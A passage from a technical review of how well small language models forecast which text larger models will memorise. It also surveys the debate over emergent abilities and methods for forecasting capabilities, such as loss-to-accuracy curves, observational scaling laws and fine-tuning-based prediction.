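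The memorisation score, the share of continuation tokens that a model gets right, is the obvious candidate, and Biderman and colleagues suggest that it may be a more natural measure. They had expected a model to get each successive token right with the same probability, so the number of passages still correct would shrink by a constant factor at every token. With a probability of 0.9, for example, 3.4% of passages would be correct for all 32 tokens. Instead, the 12-billion-parameter model's scores had a large spike at 1, which they take to mean that most memorised passages continue correctly well beyond the 32 tokens tested. If small models have a similar spike, few of their passages score just below 1, and relaxing the requirement slightly would flag few more passages.

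Chen and colleagues sorted passages into five bands by memorisation score and checked whether each passage changed band when the model grew from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and again from 2.8 to 12 billion. Most passages stayed in the same band, including over 90% of those in the highest. Passages moved less between bands in the second comparison, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that memorisation becomes more fixed in larger models. But the second increase in model size was also smaller, about fourfold compared with sevenfold.

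This stability helps precision much more than recall. Low-scoring passages are so numerous that even a tiny share of them can make up much of what a large model memorises. The 12-billion-parameter model memorises only 0.8% of the passages that the 1-billion-parameter model fails to reproduce, but these make up nearly half of all the passages it memorises. A useful score would have to distinguish that 0.8% from the rest.

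The memorisation score may be too crude for forecasting which text a large model will memorise. Chen and colleagues found that when a model gets half of a continuation right, it is usually the first half. The score therefore mostly measures how far the model gets before its first mistake. After that, the model is continuing its own text instead of the original. A model that would make only one mistake, at the third token, if it were given the original text throughout scores almost the same as one that has learned nothing.

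Measuring the probability of each token given the correct preceding text avoids this problem. In the ferry sentence, a small model might give "second" a probability of 0.3 and a medium-sized one 0.4, while another word stays at 0.5. Both models fail the exact test, but the rising probability suggests that a larger model could pass it. Eichin and colleagues used the loss to make early predictions within a single training run, and found it less informative in larger models (77% accuracy at 6.9 billion parameters against 84% at 1 billion, at the same step). They attribute this to larger models predicting ordinary text well too. A small model's loss would be useful for forecasting across sizes only if it separated passages that the large model will memorise from those it will merely predict easily.

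### Predicting from the text itself

A forecast can also use the properties of the passage. Prashanth and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns weighted features into a probability, to predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter model trained on deduplicated data had memorised. The features included the number of exact copies in the data, the number of passages with similar meaning or wording, how common the tokens are, how much the text can be compressed, and perplexity, a measure based on the loss that is low when the model predicts the text well.

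Three separate regressions, for text that is common, text that follows a simple pattern, and text that is neither, predicted memorisation better than one regression for all text. They also did better than regressions fitted to groups chosen by a search procedure. The weights suggest that separate regressions help because the factors that predict memorisation differ between groups. For rare text, each extra copy made memorisation more likely, but beyond five copies the exact number hardly mattered. Rare text was also less likely to be memorised if it contained rare tokens.

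Memorisation was more likely when the prompt was unusual and the continuation predictable, except in text that follows a simple pattern. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual prompt may appear before only one continuation, so it works like a unique index entry. A common prompt can precede many different continuations.

The regression can only explain memorisation after the fact, because it uses perplexity from the trained model. An engineer could compute the other inputs from the training data before the run and get a substitute for the perplexity from a small model, but the accuracy of that predictor is unknown. The regression also had low precision on rare text, where predictions from small models have their lowest recall. Neither approach is yet much help in predicting whether a large model will memorise a password or medical record that occurs only a few times.

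Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict from the context which tokens of a continuation a Pythia model would reproduce. The predictor did better on larger models, and better on text the model had not memorised than on text it had. The researchers connect the second result with a change in token frequency where the prompt ends and the continuation begins. On average, tokens become more common there in memorised passages and less common in unmemorised ones. The drop is larger than the rise, which may make unmemorised passages easier to recognise. Recognising them helps an engineer only if the predictor is almost never wrong, because they outnumber memorised passages by about 60 to 1.

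*Position* still lists the original problem as open: predicting, without training a large model, which sequences it will memorise from a dataset in a fixed order. The paper suggests that a solution would have to combine the model's remaining capacity, how well it has learned language by that point, and the other text competing for the same capacity. It cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. The forecasting study's first checkpoint, at 16%, falls within this range, so its recall of 0.5 may not be typical of earlier or later checkpoints.

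## Sudden changes in ability as models grow

Small test models fail to predict much of what a large model will memorise, and they show no sign of some abilities that larger models have. Their scores on these tasks stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes, and then a larger model does well. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps reflect a sudden change in the models and how many come from the scoring method. One reported jump is directly relevant to memorisation because it concerns how often the model has seen a fact.

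### Term frequency and accuracy in Pythia

In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on questions about things that appear often in their training data. They gave models trained on deduplicated data addition and multiplication problems, as well as general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The arithmetic problems had the form "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. Some prompts began with solved examples, up to 16 for arithmetic and four for TriviaQA.

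For arithmetic, they averaged the model's accuracy on each first number over all 50 second numbers and compared this average with how often the first number had occurred in the text the model had seen so far. For TriviaQA, they counted how often the important names in a question and its answer occurred together in a training sequence.

"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" reported a "significant phase change" after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. From then on, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters were more accurate on tasks whose relevant terms appeared more often in the training data. The paper reported that this link was absent from earlier checkpoints and largely absent from smaller models.

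The most detailed figures are for multiplication. They give the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus the accuracy on the rarest tenth, in percentage points. These are the gaps with four solved examples in the prompt:

| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
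| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

### A gradual rise during training

These figures show no break at step 65,000. By step 39,000, the two larger models already had gaps more than twice as wide as the 1-billion-parameter model's. The 12-billion-parameter model's gap grew fastest in the 26,000 steps before step 65,000, by 18 points, and then grew by 11, 14 and 3 points over the next three intervals. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's gap grew less evenly, but no single interval accounts for more than 40% of its total rise. A brief jump could still have occurred between two of these checkpoints.

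The later figures also include the effect of repetition, because the deduplicated models began a second pass through their data at about step 98,700. That was during the 2.8-billion-parameter model's 20-point rise between steps 91,000 and 117,000. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap in both larger models had already grown a great deal during the first pass.

The difference between model sizes is much sharper. At the end of training, the gap was 13 points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 66 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. But the size at which the gap jumps depends on the prompt. Without solved examples, the final gap was only 4 points in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 42 in the 12-billion-parameter one, so by the same test the jump would have appeared at a larger size.

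Low scores may also hide a link between frequency and accuracy in the small models. The gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers can't be larger than the accuracy on frequent numbers, and models below 1 billion parameters did badly even with 16 examples. If a model gets 1% of problems right for frequent numbers and 0.1% for rare ones, it is ten times as accurate on frequent numbers, but the gap is only 0.9 percentage points. The probability that the model gives to the right answer would be a better measure, because it can show differences between answers that the model never outputs.

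Even the 1-billion-parameter model's 13-point gap may have little to do with learning from frequent examples. The most frequent tenth contains ten numbers, almost certainly including 1. A model that always repeated the second number would get every "1 times" problem right, which would add 10 points to the group's average. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, and so easier to multiply by, which probably explains some of the gap in the larger models.

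### Abilities absent from smaller models

Biderman and colleagues called the link between frequency and accuracy an emergent property of larger models. The term "emergent" had become common through *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from smaller models' results would not have predicted the ability.

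The paper collects dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

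The last example shows that scores can stay flat as models grow and still improve at a larger size. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test, called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

The size at which an ability appears can vary between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei, Tay and colleagues think better training data and differences in design may be responsible. A forecast based on size alone would have ranked these three models incorrectly on those tasks.

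The researchers also considered whether scoring could explain the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They accepted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress on long answers, but thought this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. They also could not tell from the improving loss at what model size the score would start to rise.

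### All-or-nothing scoring

The case for scoring as the main cause comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their argument starts with a test that requires every token of an answer to be right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability

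p^L

The following table compares this strict score with a simple count of mistakes.

| Accuracy per token | All 5 tokens right | All 32 tokens right | Average number wrong out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | almost 0% | 16 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.08% | 6.4 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 3% | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 19% | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 72% | 0.3 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model makes about ten fewer mistakes in 32 tokens, but the strict score stays near 0%. As accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, it makes only about three fewer mistakes, but the strict score rises from 3% to 72%.

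To relate this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law. With N parameters and constants a and c, the loss is (c/N)^a, and since p = e^(−loss),

share of answers exactly right = e^(−L × (c/N)^a)

Longer answers move this curve towards larger models, but they don't make it steeper when size is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Whatever the length, the loss must fall about 22-fold for the score to rise from 10% to 90%. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, that rise takes more than four tenfold increases. For the whole rise to happen between two GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, the loss on the task must fall almost as fast as size grows. Strict scoring can therefore hide early progress, but a steep jump also requires performance on the particular task to improve quickly with size.

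Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply 2-digit numbers and add 4-digit numbers. Under exact scoring, accuracy on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the answer, and found that the models improved smoothly with size.

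Larger test sets removed another part of the apparent jump. A model that gets one problem in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. With enough questions, every GPT-3 model did better than chance on both arithmetic tasks, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. But outside researchers could test only four sizes of GPT-3 at the time, a small number for judging whether a curve is smooth.

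They also reviewed published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This evidence would be stronger if it came with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these metrics, since metrics used on most tasks would show most of the jumps even if the choice of metric had no effect. However, BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the other metrics rarely showed a jump. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing suitable metrics.

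### Where the scoring explanation is weak

The calculation assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue but argue that the calculation still gives the right general shape for arithmetic. It describes memorised text poorly. In the study of emergent memorisation, the Pythia models' scores did not fit a constant rate of correct tokens, because the models got many passages completely right.

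In an extreme case, a model might reproduce 90% of passages perfectly and get every token wrong in the other 10%. Its accuracy per token and its exact-match score would both be 90%, but the formula would give an exact-match score of 3%. A forecaster who measured only the average accuracy per token could underestimate the amount of extractable text by a factor of 26.

The method for finding jumps in BIG-Bench can also miss some. It uses an emergence score, which for a task on which larger models do better is

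emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / typical change between neighbouring sizes

where the typical change is the square root of the median squared difference. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the typical change is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey puts the cut-off at 100.

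Schaeffer and colleagues used claims that another researcher had identified by hand, as well as this score. The survey's other objection is that jumps remain on some tasks when the metric is changed. Its examples are modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap round, as on a clock), the periodic table, French–English translation and turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of metric depends partly on what counts as mastering a task. A phone number with one wrong digit scores well on edit distance, but it is someone else's number. For a developer worried about private data, the exact-match score measures the harm, even if a gradual metric is more useful for predicting it.

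### Thresholds in training loss

Some tests still show a threshold when scored with gradual measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the results against training loss instead of model size.

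Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which it began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems.

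The researchers checked MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability of the right option, which also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but it can improve without the model having any better idea of the answer. On a question with four options, a model that is always certain of an option picked at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve just because the model becomes less confident.

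This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results. They found that sudden jumps by LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks became smooth improvement when they used the Brier score. Some of that improvement could have come from the small models becoming less overconfident. Comparing the small models' scores with the score for giving every option equal probability would show how much.

Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below the threshold, which is more a delayed start than a sudden leap. Their result supports the claim that small models can show no sign of an ability that larger models have, but gives less support to the idea that abilities arrive all at once. They did not score GSM8K with a continuous measure, so strict scoring could still explain the threshold on its word problems.

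They suggest that the four datasets are simply harder. RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, has a similar format to MMLU, yet performance on it improved from the start. Difficulty following the multiple-choice format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole delay on MMLU.

A loss threshold becomes a size threshold when all models train on the same number of tokens. If the loss at size N is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest achievable loss and N₀ and α are constants, it falls below a threshold η once

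N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose that L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.2 and a 1-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.4 (invented figures). The loss then reaches an assumed threshold of 2.2 at about 5.4 billion parameters. If the true threshold were 2.1, the model would need about 16 billion, so an error of 0.1 in the threshold would change the predicted size about threefold. Forecasters would also have to find the threshold again for each dataset, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokeniser splits it.

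### Sudden changes within one training run

Abilities can also appear abruptly as a single model trains. In grokking, a model learns its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, and only much later learns to solve the new ones. Researchers have mostly studied this in small models that see the same few examples many times. Du and colleagues suggest that something related may happen in ordinary training, where a model could fit one pattern, such as addition, while still predicting most of its text poorly.

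A better-known example from language models involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use whatever followed it to predict the next one. If "Skellan" followed "to" earlier in a prompt, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Skellan" after the next "to". In 2022 researchers at Anthropic reported that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using the earlier parts of a prompt. The change appears as a bump in the training loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

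A model's probabilities can shift before a sudden change in ability, even while its accuracy stays flat. In Speicher and colleagues' experiments on random strings, the probabilities changed greatly while accuracy stayed on a plateau.

A change during training can look like a jump with model size if researchers compare only finished models. Suppose an ability appears at step 60,000 in a large model, 120,000 in a medium one and 200,000 in a small one. If training stops at step 143,000, the small model lacks the ability and the other two have it. Training all three for longer would move the apparent size threshold. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that smaller models do as well as larger ones once they reach the same loss.

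### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training with many random seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. For one task, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did average accuracy. But the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success. A researcher with only one run per size would probably get results close to the most common ones, and so would see a jump.

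A simplified example shows how easily this happens. Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed ones score zero, and that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises evenly, from 16% to 64%. With one run at each size, there is a 54% chance of a single clean jump from zero to 80%, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 39% chance that the score will drop at least once as the models grow.

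Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and a group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when they varied the depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. Models with one layer failed at every width, although they could add numbers of the lengths they had trained on. The threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so in a graph with one run per size, the jump would appear at a larger size than the task requires.

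The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token in the answer. One badly predicted token is enough to give a poor score on this measure, but the score changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The split between successful and failed runs was therefore not just a result of the scoring.

Because training full-sized language models hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at or above 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25%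 or more.

Much of this jump comes from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question. The models near 0% didn't produce valid answers, and a model that picks a valid answer at random gets 25%. The runs also split into separate groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, but not by their training loss, so the training loss alone would not have shown that some runs had failed.

In a third experiment, models had to turn statements into questions, for example changing "My unicorn does move" to "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order, but the two gave different answers on the test sentences. With one mixture of training data, models with three layers scored around 70%. Models with six layers applied one rule more consistently. Most applied the correct rule and scored 100%, but some applied the shortcut and scored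 zero.

These results come from small or partly reset models, so they don't show how often full-sized models split in this way. In *PolyPythias*, runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which suggests that such splits don't occur for every ability. They may occur mainly near a threshold, or on tasks where a model can end up using either of two competing methods.

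Training order may contribute to the split, because changing the seed usually changes the order too. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of fine-tuning in which data order and starting weights contributed equally to the variation between runs. The order of training examples might therefore determine whether a model close to a threshold learns the ability, though Zhao and colleagues don't measure the effect of order alone.

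### Which jumps survive a change of metric

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. One reason is that the two sides often rely on different tasks and different continuous measures:

| Reported jump | Continuous or gradual measure | Does the jump remain? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on arithmetic with long answers | Edit distance | No |
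| LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks | Brier score | No, but lower confidence may explain part of the improvement |
| MMLU and C-Eval as training loss falls | Probability of the right option | Yes, as a delayed start |
| Adding numbers longer than those in training | Largest loss on any token | Yes, between groups of runs |
| MMLU in partly reset Qwen models | Loss on the answers | Yes, between groups of runs |
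| Turning statements into questions | Loss on the test sentences | Yes, between groups of runs |
| Formation of induction heads | Training loss | Yes, within a training run |
| Frequency and accuracy in Pythia | None reported | Unknown, but the rise during training looks gradual |

Scoring answers by edit distance removes a sudden jump when models get steadily closer to the right answer, as GPT-3 did in arithmetic. It helps much less when a model has to choose between a correct method and a shortcut, because a model that uses the shortcut may be confidently wrong. No metric can reveal early progress if the probability of the right answer is still at chance.

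The share of sudden jumps in ability that would remain under a different metric is unknown. Zhao and colleagues, citing Schaeffer and colleagues, put it at 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the clearest jumps. But that figure seems to be the remainder after subtracting the 92% of claimed jumps that appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. The rest appeared under other metrics, which alone doesn't show that they would remain if the metric changed. Some of the 92% might also remain, as the jump on MMLU did in the models of Du and colleagues.

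## How well capability forecasts have done

On some tests, small models already score above chance, so a developer can forecast a larger model's score before training it by extending the trend. Published methods do this fairly well. On other tests, small models score at chance, and the developer has to predict whether a larger model will do better and at what size. There is less evidence on how well methods do this, and most of it is recent.

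### From loss to task scores

The most common method has two steps, because loss follows a smoother trend than accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used it to forecast two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from 16 small models of 190 million to 1.3 billion. The first step predicts the loss on a test's correct answers from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

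loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second step converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

The constant b is the accuracy expected from guessing, a + b is the highest possible accuracy, L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. An error in the first step therefore changes the predicted accuracy most when the loss is near L₀. If a is 0.75 and k is 10 (invented values), an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by nearly 4 points near L₀ and by almost nothing at either end of the curve.

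The larger target took about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. Across eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter one. On four tests, including MMLU, both forecasts came within 2 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where they were about 17% below the true scores.

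Predicting accuracy instead from the loss on ordinary web pages cut the ARC-Challenge error to 1.4% for the smaller target, but raised the MMLU error for the larger one from 0.7% to 5.0%. The forecasts tended to be worst on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated most over its last ten checkpoints (a correlation of 0.82 across ten tests), so large fluctuations are a useful warning sign.

The good result on MMLU depends on how the models answered. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the full text of each answer. They say that the ability to pick an answer's letter from a list appears only at several billion parameters, more than any of their small models had. Performance on the same questions can therefore be predictable in one format and jump in another.

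Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute C:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. If a model scores 20% and one with ten times the compute scores 40%, their formula predicts 59% for the next tenfold increase and 74% for the one after. On 12 tests, the forecasts for larger held-out models missed by 2.0 points on average, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a direct comparison, the formula missed by 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues think that errors in the first step grow in the second.

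Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with errors of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy in a single step. The two studies used different formulas. Krajewski and colleagues also extrapolated over a much shorter distance, to at most 6.7 times the compute, and left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance. Their result is good evidence about tests on which models have already begun to improve, but gives little evidence of when improvement will begin.

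Even the loss is hard to extrapolate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss trends to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They could see no trend when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 combinations the trend was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings, so a forecaster who tries only a few combinations at every size will probably overestimate the benefit of size. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when the trend is extended.

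### The probability of the right answer

Researchers who think better metrics can repair forecasts recommend predicting the probability of the right answer, which can rise while accuracy stays flat. The first step of the two-step method effectively does this, because it predicts the loss on an answer, which is calculated from the answer's probability. Bhagia and colleagues predicted this loss for the two held-out OLMo 2 models with average errors of 5.2% and 6.6%. OpenAI had earlier forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI found the average improved smoothly even though larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

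A forecaster usually still has to turn the probability into a score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows how this step can fail on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

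Researchers tested five model families, including Pythia, on 12 sets of questions and measured how closely the result on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log-probability of the right answer. The share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the answer choices. Scoring each question as right or wrong reduced the share further, and using the Brier score did not help.

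This is a serious objection to the idea that any continuous metric will work, but it applies most directly to single questions. Many of the fluctuations cancel out over a whole test, which is probably why Bhagia and colleagues could predict MMLU accuracy so closely from the loss on the right answers alone. Similarly, the total amount a model memorises is much easier to forecast than whether it will memorise a particular passage.

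### Tests with no simple trend

Studies that report accurate forecasts often choose tests on which small models give a clear signal. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) followed a simple trend as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or jumped.

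The 39% partly reflects how the study was set up, so it is not a fixed property of language models. Ten of the tests also appeared in a second study, and three of them gave different results there. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

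These cases support both sides of the argument. Some irregular results came from the experiment's design, and a better design could remove them. But a forecaster who sees a clean trend in someone else's models can't assume it will hold in their own. On one reading test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed to produce the better models.

### Learning from released models

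A single model family usually has three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a rapid rise. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined data from 77 released models in 21 families. Compute alone predicts performance poorly across families, because some developers get better results than others from the same amount. The researchers therefore described each model by its scores on eight standard tests, which they reduced to three numbers. These captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%.

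An S-shaped curve then links the three numbers to the score on the test of interest. Within a model family, the first number rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a forecaster can extend the trend to a larger model and read the predicted score from the curve.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones, using four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had classed as emergent, including 3-digit subtraction. With many models on the graph, the jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the mean squared error was much lower than for forecasts based on compute. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas and checked them four months later on 20 newer models. The forecasts remained accurate, even for a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters.

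This is some of the best evidence against unpredictable jumps, because the researchers could not adjust the formulas to fit the newer models. But the main tests used the stronger models' actual scores on the standard tests, so they show that one ability can be predicted from others, which is easier than predicting all of them before training. The method also needs some weak models that have begun to improve. There is even less evidence that it works for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, because the researchers held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and only GPT-4 on the other.

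*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also learns from public models, but does not assume a particular curve. It trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tests, the average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves. The method also worked on model families and sizes it had not been trained on. If accuracy has not yet changed, however, only the losses can help the network predict a later change.

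*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecasts how good the best model will be by a certain date. It uses the release date to predict a rating based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, then uses the rating to predict a test score. In tests on past data, this method did about as well as the best of five alternatives. The paper argues that extrapolating compute within existing model families would give forecasts that are too low, because it misses improvements in training methods.

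### Bringing the jump forward

If no small model scores above chance, the forecaster can try to make one do so. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump occur at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. The more examples they used, the earlier it came. Like Du and colleagues, they work with a loss threshold, T, below which accuracy starts to rise:

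accuracy = floor + slope × max(T − loss, 0)

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

T(n) = c + m × (log n)^α

To forecast a model without fine-tuning, they reduce n, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose that the jump comes at a loss of 2.06 with 8,000 examples, 1.98 with 1,000 and 1.92 with 250 (invented figures). Plotted against the logarithm of n, these losses fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line to five examples puts the jump at a loss of 1.76, which no small model has yet reached.

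Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. On all four, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, which met their criterion for success.

The researchers also made a forecast for Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They put the threshold about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. By their conversion from loss to model size, reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters, 4.6 times as many as that model has, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 in the threshold would change the predicted size by a factor of more than two. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta did not release a larger Llama 2 model.

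The method also forecasts only a short way ahead. Snell and colleagues left out later checkpoints to find the earliest successful forecast, then compared the compute of the last checkpoint it used with that of the first model to show the ability. The gap was 4.3-fold for MMLU, 3.9-fold for GSM8K, 2.3-fold for CoLA and 1.9-fold for CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, a later forecast failed even though it used more data. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability that is already there. They suspect the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

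Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help H, even in models that score near zero without it. Above a minimum score, they fit one curve to all models and all levels of help:

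accuracy = lowest + (highest − lowest) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute. C and H are terms in the same sum, so help can substitute for compute. For example, if β₂ is four times β₁, showing half the solution (H = 0.5) has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

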